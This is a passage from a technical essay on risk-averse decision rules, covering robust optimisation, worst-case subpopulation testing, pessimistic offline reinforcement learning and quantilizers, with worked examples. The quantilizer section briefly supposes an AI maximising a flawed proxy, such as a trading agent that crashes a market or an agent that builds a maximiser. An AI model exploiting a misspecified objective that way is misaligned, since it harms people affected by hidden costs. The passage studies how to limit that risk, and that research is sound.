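A fixed radius can still be the right choice. For one kind of divergence, it gives the tightest bound for a designer who wants the probability of a broken guarantee to fall exponentially as data accumulate. It also makes sense when the distribution changes from one draw to the next, which Fröhlich and Williamson describe and which can happen when a model serves several groups of people. The set then describes the source of the data, so it should not shrink to a point as more data accumulate.

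### Disasters that are not in the data

If Risky fails 5% of the time, about 13% of forty-trial records contain no disaster. After such a record, every distribution in the χ² ball gives disaster a probability of zero, whatever the radius, so the agent values Risky at 20. The guarantee should hold 97.5% of the time but holds only about 87%. KL balls have the same problem.

One repair is to swap the arguments and require KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r. The set then contains the distributions under which the recorded data would not have been too improbable. Ten trials without a disaster are compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 17.5%.

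A Wasserstein ball instead limits how much probability the adversary can move and how far. Each move counts as the amount of probability times the distance between the two outcomes, and the total can't exceed the radius. The adversary can therefore put probability on outcomes that have never been recorded, but less on those farther from the recorded ones. If a disaster is at distance 1 from an ordinary run, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary turn 10% of ordinary runs into disasters. At distance 10, the same radius allows only 1%. The designer has to choose these distances, and data give little help for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

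Wasserstein balls are also easier to combine than divergence balls. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses the overlap of two Wasserstein balls, each around a different estimate of the same distribution. Divergence balls would not work there because the two estimates put their probability on different outcomes, so the balls may have no distribution in common. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) allows different kinds of sets, including divergence, Wasserstein and moment sets, within one problem.

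### Worst-case subpopulations

A third construction measures how badly a model could perform on part of the population it serves. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) choose attributes Z, such as age and region, and a minimum share α. A subpopulation is any distribution Q of those attributes for which the whole population is a mixture aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α. This is equivalent to capping the density ratio at 1/α, so the worst case is the CVaR at level α of the average payoff given Z.

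The averaging makes the choice of Z important. If Z carries no information about a case, every case has the same average and the worst case is the mean. If Z determines the payoff, the worst case is the ordinary CVaR. Between these extremes, the adversary can pick out disadvantaged kinds of people but not individuals who were merely unlucky. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand, which helps when the worst-served group is an unexpected combination of attributes.

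Li and colleagues used data on 4,788 patients to test four models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In the worst 5% subpopulation, the prediction error was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well there as the more complicated ones.

Li and colleagues also allow several subpopulation sizes at once. Their generalised measure takes a weighted average of the CVaRs for different sizes α under each weighting in a set, and uses the lowest of these averages. They prove that these measures are the law-invariant coherent ones, given two technical conditions and a probability space without atoms. They acknowledge that this is essentially Kusuoka's theorem, but add the interpretation that choosing a law-invariant coherent measure means deciding how much protection minorities of each size should get.

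### Where the match ends

Li and colleagues also write that their measure can represent any worst case over distribution shifts, but that claim is too broad. Suppose four types of patient are equally common. One hospital treats types 1 and 2, another treats types 3 and 4, and 𝒬 contains each hospital's patient distribution. A model that fails on types 1 and 2 fails every patient at the first hospital, while a model that fails on types 1 and 3 fails half the patients at each hospital. Both models fail half of all patients, so a law-invariant measure must rate them equally, but the worst case over hospitals is twice as bad for the first model.

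The table applies four sets to Risky after ten trials without a disaster. Law invariance here is relative to P̂.

| Set | Unrecorded outcomes allowed? | Law-invariant? | Value of Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² ball, r = 0.384 | No | Yes | 20 |
| Worst 10% subpopulation | No | Yes | 20 |
| Reversed KL ball, 95% level | Yes | No | −1 |
| Wasserstein ball, distance 1, radius 0.1 | Yes | No | 8 |

Two payoffs that agree on every recorded outcome have the same distribution under the empirical measure P̂, so a law-invariant risk measure must value them equally, even if one of them would be catastrophic in an outcome that has not yet occurred. If an agent is wary of unrecorded catastrophes, its risk measure therefore cannot be law-invariant under P̂, though it can still be coherent.

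Sets of distributions that depend on the decision are harder to fit into the theory. Suppose plan A pays 21 if a component works and −99 if it fails, while plan B pays 20 or −100, so A pays 1 more either way. Engineers have tested A less, so the agent considers failure rates of up to 30% for A and up to 10% for B. The worst-case expected payoffs are −15 for A and 8 for B, and the agent picks B. If the component would fail in the same circumstances under both plans, this choice is a mistake and violates monotonicity. But if the plan affects whether the component fails, the choice is reasonable, and the designer can restore a single fixed set by treating "fails under A" and "fails under B" as separate outcomes. A set that changes with the decision is compatible with coherence if it is shorthand for a larger fixed set, but otherwise it may not be.

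### Letting the evidence set the radius

A single radius for a whole dataset treats familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October, give each case its own radius. For a new input x, their method compares the neural network's internal representation of x with those of the training examples, and counts each example according to its similarity. The total is the evidence e(x), and the weighted shares of the labels form a local estimate p̂. The set for x contains every p with

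KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e(x),

where α is a plausibility level. The radius shrinks as one over the amount of data, as in the Risky example, but only the relevant data count. From this set the method derives a range for each label's probability. It then chooses the prediction whose expected loss beyond a cut-off is smallest in the worst case over those ranges. The cut-off comes from held-out data and corresponds to a CVaR level τ. So α controls caution about ignorance, while τ controls caution about bad luck.

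In a driving task, a short route through three hazardous cells had a higher expected reward than a detour but ended in a crash in about 27% of drives. The agents planned from a fixed dataset with only a few observations of each hazard. An agent that maximised estimated reward always took the short route. An agent that applied CVaR to the estimated odds took it whenever the data contained no crash, because the estimated crash probability was then zero and CVaR didn't account for crashes. The agent with both kinds of caution never crashed. But the detour was always the right choice, so this test can't distinguish good judgement from a blanket refusal to enter hazardous cells.

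When the researchers corrupted medical images with increasing severity, the sets grew as accuracy fell, while those from earlier methods barely changed. The full method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on CVaR at the 1%, 5% and 20% levels, but its average loss was slightly higher when the corruption was mild. Löhr and colleagues note that the method relies on the quality of the network's representations, and it has no formal guarantee yet.

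### Prediction sets and the return of VaR

Conformal prediction turns any predictor into one that outputs a set of labels, guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee assumes only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show that if the set is all an agent knows and α is below one half, the best policy in the worst case is to take the action whose worst payoff over the labels in the set is highest.

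They also proved a converse. Suppose an agent promises a payoff for each case and must keep its promises with a probability of at least 1 − α overall. The policy that maximises its average promise is always equivalent to choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff over some well-designed prediction set.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the resulting method on chest X-rays, using a table of utilities for each combination of diagnosis and treatment. An agent that maximised expected utility under a calibrated model chose no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. At α = 0.02, the new method reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task with α = 0.05, it made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%.

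This looks like DRO, but the underlying measure is VaR because the promise is a quantile. The best prediction set also depends on the action. It contains the labels for which the chosen action yields at least the promised amount, so it leaves out those for which the action turns out badly. With Risky and α = 10%, the set can leave out the disaster, so the agent promises 20 and chooses Risky. At α = 1%, the set must include the disaster, so the agent chooses Safe. The method therefore protects against a disaster only if α is smaller than the disaster's probability. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can fail for a particular group of patients.

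### Too cautious, or cautious about the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues object that most DRO methods guard against shifts "modeled after mathematical convenience", which are hard to interpret and often produce overly conservative models. A ball contains every distribution within its radius, including many that no real change would produce. Li and colleagues concede that their own measure may be too conservative when the attributes have a natural geometry, because the adversary can assemble a subpopulation from unrelated kinds of people.

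The opposite failure, in which a large set leaves out the change that occurs, is more dangerous for an agent. In the driving task, the agent that applied CVaR to the estimated odds guarded against every reweighting of its data up to a limit. The data contained no crashes, so none of those reweightings included one, and a larger radius would not have helped.

One reply is to use the worst case to test models instead of training them on it. This avoids the drawbacks of robust training, and the designer doesn't have to commit to one α. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the minimum acceptable performance and reporting the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still achieves it in the worst case. For Risky and a required value of 10, that size is 60%, so some groups that make up more than half the population would do worse under Risky than under Safe.

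One test of this used satellite images, in which models had to identify land use from 62 categories. Four models were about 60% accurate on images from before 2013. The table compares the average loss of the two that matter most (lower is better).

| Model | Loss on earlier images | Loss on 2016–2018 images | Loss on 2016–2018 images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
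| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |

DenseNet IRM had the lower average loss on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT did better on the worst-case subpopulation test, which used only those images, and it also did better on the later images. This is good evidence that a worst case over subpopulations can anticipate a real shift, but it comes from one dataset, and the groups on which the models later did badly were already present in the earlier images. The test helped to choose between the models but could not make either reliable. CLIP WiSE-FT classified only 38% of the later African images correctly, compared with 56% of all the later images.

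## Is pessimism in offline reinforcement learning a risk measure?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. It usually learns by experiment, which does no harm in a simulator. But Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and that experiments on real people can hurt them. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't experiment and has to find a good policy using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, such as hospital records.

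A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. This is called the optimiser's curse, and uneven data make it worse. Suppose 1,000 trials show that one action gives an average reward of about 0.6. Twenty other actions each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the dataset holds four trials of each. The chance that at least one of the twenty gave a reward of 1 in three or more of its four trials is over 99.9%. The greedy agent will then choose an action worth 0.5 and estimate its value as at least 0.75.

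The errors also spread when decisions follow one another. The agent estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, so an overestimate at a late step inflates the estimates at every earlier step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that standard algorithms trained only on a fixed dataset did worse than the policy that had collected the data, even if that policy was a half-trained, mediocre agent.

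### Choosing by a lower bound

A pessimistic agent ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, a number that the true value exceeds with high probability. For the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval

sample mean ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

which contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies it at δ = 0.05 to a bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice among several options, called arms.

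| Arm | Samples | Sample mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1 |

A greedy agent picks B, while a pessimistic agent picks A. If B's average stayed at 0.80, the pessimistic agent would switch to B once the dataset held 32 samples of it.

Jiang and Xie give a short proof of what the rule achieves. Let R(a) be the true mean of an arm and L(a) its lower bound, let a\* be the best arm and â the pessimist's choice. If all the bounds hold, then

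R(a\*) − R(â) ≤ R(a\*) − L(â) ≤ R(a\*) − L(a\*).

The first step uses R(â) ≥ L(â), and the second holds because â has the highest lower bound. The pessimist therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best arm, however badly it misjudges the other arms.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this to Markov decision processes, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It sets the value after the final step to 0 and works backwards from there. At each step h it does the following.

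1. For every state s and action a, it estimates from the data the expected immediate reward plus the lower bound already computed for the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a). The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, they exceed the error of the estimate for all states, actions and steps at once.
3. It raises negative results to 0 and cuts results above H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
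4. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest result, which becomes the lower bound L_h(s) for that state.

Induction shows that L_h(s) is a lower bound on the learned policy's true value. Suppose the bound holds at the next step. The penalty covers the estimation error, so the result of step 2 is at most the true expected reward plus the next step's lower bound, and that sum is at most the policy's true value.

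The guarantee has the same form as for bandits. Compared with the best policy π\*, the learned policy loses at most

2 × the sum over h of E_π\*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

which is twice the total penalty that π\* would meet along its own path. The only condition on the dataset is that it comes from the environment in which the agent will act. If a hospital changes its procedures after the records end, the guarantee no longer applies.

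A Hoeffding penalty grows with the range of possible returns and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls it overly pessimistic and favours Bernstein penalties, which replace the range with an estimated standard deviation. For a single choice, the main part of a Bernstein penalty is the gap between the average observed return and the worst expected return over a χ² ball around the data, with a radius that shrinks as 1/n.

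### The same rule as a worst case

The subtraction of penalties amounts to a worst case over environments. Let 𝓜 contain every environment in which the quantity estimated in step 1 lies within Γ_h(s, a) of its estimate, for all states, actions and steps. The real environment belongs to 𝓜 with probability at least 1 − ξ. By the induction above, the learned policy earns at least L₁ on average in every member of 𝓜. One member has the estimated transitions and reduced rewards, some perhaps below 0, chosen so that no policy earns more than L₁ there. Writing J(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in environment M, this gives

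L₁ = max over π of { min over M in 𝓜 of J(π, M) }.

A problem of this form is a robust Markov decision process. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that this framework covers conservative methods both with and without an explicit model of the environment, and that these methods differ only in their choice of 𝓜 and in how strictly they guard against the worst case.

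Suppose an outcome specifies what every action would lead to in every state. Each environment is then a probability distribution over outcomes, J(π, M) is an expected payoff, and the inner minimum is a worst-case expectation over a fixed set of these distributions. So for any given dataset, this kind of pessimism maximises the cautious value of a coherent risk measure, as DRO does. The measure isn't law-invariant, so it can discount poorly understood options. For example, if two arms have identical sample averages, it gives a higher value to the one with more trials.

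The argument depends on using one set of environments for all policies. An agent could instead form a posterior distribution over environments and rank each policy by the 5% quantile of its expected return. This would apply VaR to the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so the ranking criterion would inherit VaR's failure of subadditivity.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical reason to take the worst case over a set. They want an estimate of a policy's average reward whose probability of being too high falls exponentially, at a chosen rate, as data accumulate. The worst case over a suitable set of environments is the least conservative estimate that meets this standard. However, their set links the transition probabilities of different states, so an adversary can't choose them state by state, and problems of this type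 are NP-hard in general. Pessimistic value iteration takes little computation because its adversary can lower the value of each state and action separately.

### What the dataset has to cover

Jiang and Xie measure a policy's coverage by the largest density ratio between the states and actions it visits and those in the dataset. In an environment shaped like a tree of ten yes-or-no choices, each of the 1,024 paths is a policy. Data spread evenly over the tree give every path a ratio of 1,024 at the last step, and no dataset can give every path a lower ratio. The usual guarantee for a greedy agent requires all-policy coverage because it depends on the worst-covered policy.

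A pessimistic algorithm needs only single-policy coverage. If half of the records follow one good path, the ratio for that path is 2. The algorithm is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as that path, with an error proportional to √(2/n) instead of at least √(1,024/n), which is about 23 times as large.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that the data cover, which may not be the best policy overall. An agent that learns from hospital records can nearly match the best treatment rule that the doctors followed often, even if a better rule exists that they never tried. It can also do better than the doctors did on average, since it may combine their good decisions and drop the bad ones.

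### Caution that fades with data

Pessimism weakens as evidence accumulates, as does the worst case over a confidence interval, but the 10% CVaR of Risky at the estimated odds stays at −40. In the table, 5% of Risky's trials are disasters, and Safe is always worth 10. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound on the mean, with the margin multiplied by 120 because Risky's payoffs range from −100 to 20.

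| Trials of Risky | Lower bound on the mean | Lower bound on the 10% CVaR | Lower bound on the 70% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −11.8 | −100 | −25.4 |
| 400 | 5.9 | −100 | −0.2 |
| 4,000 | 11.4 | −65.8 | 7.7 |
| 40,000 | 13.2 | −48.1 | 10.3 |

The pessimist switches to Risky after about 1,660 trials, while an agent that applies the 10% CVaR to the estimated odds never does.

The last two columns combine both kinds of caution, using a method from Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, such as a patient's age, before it makes a single choice. The method first estimates the whole distribution of payoffs under each policy π, by reweighting the records in which the recorded action is the one that π would take. It also computes a radius R(π) that bounds the error in every cumulative probability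 at once. It then chooses the policy with the highest

V(estimated distribution) − K × R(π),

where K is the most that V can change per unit of error in the cumulative probabilities. In one version, if the data contain no chance of observing π's action for some patients, the method assigns those patients the worst possible payoff.

The proof for the two arms also works with a risk measure in place of the mean, and it bounds the loss by 2K × R(π\*). The data need to cover only the best policy, and the bound shrinks as 1/√n. Wan and colleagues conclude that caution about bad luck does not make learning statistically harder. This is true of the rate, but K can be much larger than for the mean. If payoffs span a range D, K is D for the mean and D/α for CVaR at level α, so at α = 10% the bound requires a hundred times as much data for the same precision. In the table, an agent that uses the 70%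 CVaR would accept Risky if it knew the odds, but it needs about 26,600 trials before it does.

K is infinite for some measures, including the spectral measure with φ(t) = √t, suggested earlier for designers who want caution to grow as disasters become rarer and larger. A tiny error in the probability of a disaster can change this measure's value a great deal, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also requires bounded payoffs, and Wan and colleagues leave decisions over several steps to future work.

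### Does thin data call for pessimism?

The lower-bound proof shows that pessimism is safe in one sense, but not that other rules are worse. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares rules that score each arm by its sample mean plus c/√n, where n is the number of samples from that arm. The rule is pessimistic if c is negative, greedy if c is zero, and optimistic if c is positive, in which case it favours arms with little data. For any c within the usual confidence range, whether negative, zero or positive, the worst-case regret (the gap between the best arm's mean and the chosen arm's) is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

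Pessimism protects the agent's guaranteed payoff, but an agent that wants to limit its regret may choose differently. If the intervals in the table are correct, an agent that picks A could have a regret of up to 0.44, because B might be worth 1 and A only 0.56. An agent that picks B could have a regret of up to 0.52. Both worst cases come from the uncertainty about B, which neither rule can reduce. If B's sample mean were 0.90, picking B would have the smaller worst-case regret, but a pessimist would still pick A because B's lower bound would be only 0.22.

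Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of a good arm. Optimism does well in the less common case where the data contain many trials of all the bad arms and few of the good ones. If chance determines which arms are well sampled, pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism in at least 99% of cases with 100 arms, but only in at least half of cases with two. Simulations showed the same trend in actual regret.

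Jin and colleagues also call pessimism minimax optimal, by a standard that distinguishes it from other rules because it accounts for how much information the data contain about the best policy. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar result by dividing regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. On that scale pessimism is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the scale discounts large losses when the data contain little information about the best arm, which is when pessimism does badly. The result therefore describes when pessimism works and is not an independent reason to adopt it. The axioms behind maxmin expected utility do provide such a reason, but only for an agent that already accepts aversion to ambiguity.

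### Which worst case?

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) finds that researchers use "pessimism" for two different rules. Policy-centric pessimism picks the policy π with the best worst case across environments M (max over π of min over M). Value-centric pessimism swaps the order. It finds the environment whose best policy earns the least, then picks that policy.

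In their example, the data leave two possible worlds and the agent has two actions.

| Action | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

An agent using policy-centric pessimism picks x. An agent using value-centric pessimism plans for world 2, because the best available payoff is lower there (0.51, compared with 1 in world 1), and so it picks y. If world 1 is the real one, the value-centric agent loses 1, while the policy-centric agent can lose at most 0.02 in either world.

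Only the policy-centric rule maximises a coherent value. The value-centric rule evaluates every policy in a single environment, and the choice of environment depends on the available actions. If the agent gains a third action that yields reward 0 in world 1 and reward 2 in world 2, world 1 becomes the more pessimistic environment, and the rule then ranks x above y.

In pessimistic value iteration the two rules agree, because the environment with all the reduced rewards is both the worst case for the learned policy and the one where the best achievable return is lowest. They can disagree when evidence that one action is better is also evidence that another is worse. Designers use the value-centric rule because many algorithms learn only how well the best policy would do from each state, not how well an arbitrary policy would do.

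Liu and colleagues also prove that even a small confidence set can be of little use. In their construction, the data cover the best policy and only four value functions are possible. The agent must choose between two first actions whose values differ by Δ, and each leads to a different later state. In one of these states, a safe action is best. In the other, two actions that never appear in the data give rewards of 1 and −2, but the agent doesn't know which gives which. Until the agent can tell the two first actions apart, it risks a loss of more than 0.5, however small Δ is. The number of samples it needs can grow as the smaller of 1/Δ² and the square root of the number of states.

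### Averaging over environments instead

A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over the possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ni and colleagues compare this agent with a conservative one in an example with two arms and 100 rounds of play. The dataset contains only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. With a large enough penalty, the conservative agent plays this arm in every round, however good the other arm is. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm for a few rounds, then keeps whichever arm seems better. It loses a little reward if the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

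The NEUBAY algorithm applies this idea to simulated robots. It uses the dataset to train 100 models, each representing one possible environment, and a policy with memory that can infer during an episode which environment it is in. NEUBAY doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty. To prevent overestimation, it simulates long stretches of behaviour, often 64 to 512 steps, so that its estimates depend more on simulated rewards and less on predictions of later rewards. However, it stops a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so some caution about unfamiliar situations remains.

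NEUBAY had the highest mean score so far on seven of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average on each group of tasks was below that of the best conservative method shown here (for Adroit and AntMaze, the best conservative method that learns a model of the environment).

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
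| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pattern within these groups fits the two-armed example fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, where a policy that stays close to the data has little to gain. It was also among the best on five of the seven with better behaviour and moderately broad coverage, but on only three of the 15 with narrow coverage. Heavy penalties made NEUBAY much worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. But on one dataset of a hopping robot, a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

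These results are good evidence against the view that offline learning always needs explicit pessimism, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous applications. As is usual on these benchmarks, Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, which a hospital couldn't do safely. A simulated robot also does no harm when it falls over.

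Defenders of conservatism can reply that a Bayesian agent's advantage comes from experimenting after deployment, so the agent has to survive its experiments. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the examples of a clinical trial that can't keep assigning a harmful treatment while an algorithm learns, and a self-driving car that has to be reliable from the start.

In the two-armed example, suppose one try reveals the unseen arm's mean payoff, and every mean from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Trying the arm raises the expected total over 100 rounds from 50 to about 62. A Bayesian agent would therefore try it even with an almost 20% chance that doing so ends the run with a total of zero. A designer can discourage this by giving that outcome a large negative payoff, but has to foresee the danger first. A pessimistic agent stays with the known arm even if the designer didn't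 foresee the danger, and Cohen and Hutter's agent could call on its mentor.

A pessimistic agent still reliably refuses an untried arm only when it has a well-tested alternative. If rewards can't fall below 0, an arm with no data has a lower bound of 0. After only two trials of arm B, averaging 0.80, Hoeffding's lower bound for B is negative, so it is raised to 0 as well. If these two arms are the only options, the rule ranks them equally.

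## Is a quantilizer a risk-averse agent?

A pessimistic agent is cautious about its payoff estimates when data are thin, but it assumes the payoff scale is correct. If the recorded payoffs are wrong, more data only make it more confident in the wrong ranking. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that relies less on the ranking. MIRI's announcement of the proposal, *New paper*, gives the example of a stock-trading agent that maximises its winnings regardless of whether it crashes the market.

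Taylor's q-quantilizer ranks actions by their expected proxy payoff U(a) and draws one at random from the best fraction q of a base policy γ, such as human behaviour. Going down the ranking, it gives each action a probability of γ(a)/q until the total reaches 1, and the last action gets the remainder. For example, if humans take the best action 2% of the time and the second best 8% of the time, a 0.05-quantilizer takes the best with probability 0.4 and the second best with probability 0.6. At q = 1 the agent imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it ends up always choosing the highest-ranked action that γ ever takes.

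### Why this rule and no other

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true payoff. The designers don't know c, so they want a limit that holds whatever c is. They might require that a policy P expect at most 1/q times the hidden cost that γ expects:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) for every c ≥ 0.

Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy payoff of all policies that meet this condition. The proof is short.

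1. Take a cost of 1 for a single action and 0 for all others. The condition then becomes P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, so every density ratio is at most 1/q.
2. Conversely, if P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives the condition for any c. The condition and the cap on density ratios are therefore equivalent.
3. Suppose a policy within the cap gives some probability to one action while a higher-ranked action still has room under its cap. Moving probability to the higher-ranked action raises the expected proxy payoff. Apart from ties, only the quantilizer allows no such improvement.

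The cost can also be the chance that an action leads to a particular event. An agent that aims for merely good results, for example, might get them by building a maximiser. If humans would do that once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000.

An agent could not fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, a possibility raised by a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to the idea. The fraction measures probability under γ, not the number of actions. If humans would choose one of the variations once in 10,000 decisions, the variations have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 under γ, however many there are.

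### The CVaR envelope with the agent in charge

The CVaR envelope also caps density ratios, at 1/α. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) states this cap for finitely many outcomes. If we replace outcomes with actions, ordinary probabilities with γ, and α with q, the envelope becomes the set of policies that satisfy the quantilizer's cap.

The two rules use this set in opposite ways. CVaR's adversary picks the distribution with the lowest expected payoff, while the quantilizer picks the one with the highest and then acts on it:

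E[U] for the quantilizer = max over P ≤ γ/q of E_P[U] = −CVaR_q(−U).

This is the mean proxy payoff in the best fraction q of γ. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/α as the adversary's "perturbation budget". A quantilizer is optimistic towards the proxy because it uses the same budget, with q in place of α, to raise its expected proxy payoff. Lowering q therefore makes it bolder, whereas lowering α makes a CVaR agent more cautious.

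The envelope also limits the hidden cost, because the quantilizer's policy belongs to the envelope and so its expected cost can't exceed the highest expected cost over the envelope. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) defines the dual form of CVaR as this maximum when the variable is a cost. The maximum equals the mean hidden cost in the costliest fraction q of γ.

This bound, the mean hidden cost of the costliest fraction q of γ, is at least as tight as Taylor's, which is 1/q times the average cost under γ. The costliest fraction contributes q times its mean to that average, so its mean can't exceed Taylor's bound. The two bounds are equal when all the hidden cost lies within a fraction q of γ, but Taylor's can be much larger. If every action has a hidden cost of 1, Taylor's bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 100, while this bound is 1.

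### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose γ is uniform over 1,000 actions, whose proxy scores run from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. The top-scoring action causes hidden harm of 1,000, and the others cause none.

| Agent | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden harm | Expected true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| CVaR agent that sees only the proxy | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
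| 0.01-quantilizer | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| Base policy | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |

The CVaR agent does as badly as the maximiser at every level α. Each action's proxy score is certain, and the CVaR of a certain payoff is the payoff itself, so both agents maximise the same quantity.

The 0.01-quantilizer draws from ten actions and has a 10% chance of picking the harmful one, which is much lower than the maximiser's chance but a hundred times the base policy's. If the harm ended the run, few designers would accept that risk. The 0.1-quantilizer's proxy score is less than five points lower, and its chance of causing the harm is ten times smaller, at 1%.

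### A worst case over objectives

A second view of quantilizers, also from Taylor, helps designers choose q. Suppose they know that the proxy never understates the true payoff and overstates it by at most k on average under γ. They want the best guarantee over all true objectives that fit this description.

For a given policy P, an adversary who chooses the hidden costs would put all of them on the action with the largest density ratio, where they do the most damage relative to their average under γ. So

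min over c of E_P[U − c] = E_P[U] − k × (the largest value of P(a)/γ(a)).

Among policies whose largest density ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest E_P[U]. The best policy is therefore a quantilizer, and the best q maximises M(q) − k/q, where M(q) is the mean proxy payoff in the top fraction q. In the example, k is 1, so the best q is about 0.14 and the guaranteed payoff is about 85.9. If k were above about 50, imitating γ would give the best guarantee.

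The designer can also find the guarantee v directly by solving E_γ[max(U − v, 0)] = k. The agent then draws from the actions whose proxy scores are above v. A less accurate proxy means a lower v and a larger q.

Seen this way, a quantilizer is the maxmin agent that Gilboa and Schmeidler described, except that its ignorance is about its objective. Each possible objective is treated as a state of the world in which action a has payoff U(a) − c(a). The agent has no probabilities for these states and maximises its worst expected payoff across them. That worst case is the cautious value of a coherent risk measure. A quantilizer with a well-chosen q is therefore averse to ambiguity about its objective, but it assumes the rest of its world model is correct.

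This also explains why the agent draws at random. Another commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* asks why it shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile. In the example, any single action has a density ratio of 1,000, so an adversary could give that action a hidden loss of 1,000, and no fixed choice can guarantee more than −900. As with the urn of unknown composition, the agent raises its worst case by making a random choice that the adversary can't predict. If the designers knew how the proxy's errors were distributed, they could work out the best single action and would have no reason to randomise.

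### Known gambles are still attractive

Suppose human operators choose Risky, which has a 5% chance of disaster, in 5% of sessions and Safe in the rest. Risky has the higher expected payoff, so a 0.05-quantilizer that ranks actions by expected payoff chooses it every time. The chance of disaster per session rises from 0.25% under the operators to 5%. Taylor's guarantee still holds, because it allows up to a 20-fold increase, but the agent shows no aversion to bad luck and avoids a known gamble only to the extent that the base policy does.

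The theorem doesn't require the ranking to use expected payoffs. If the designer ranks actions by their 10% CVaR, Safe scores 10 and Risky −40, and any quantilizer with q up to 0.95 always takes Safe. The ranking then accounts for bad luck, while the cap guards against errors in the objective. The quantilizer averages the CVaRs of the actions it might draw, which isn't quite the same as maximising the CVaR of the agent's overall payoff under a cap, because the CVaR of a random pick can differ from that average.

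### When hidden effects can be good

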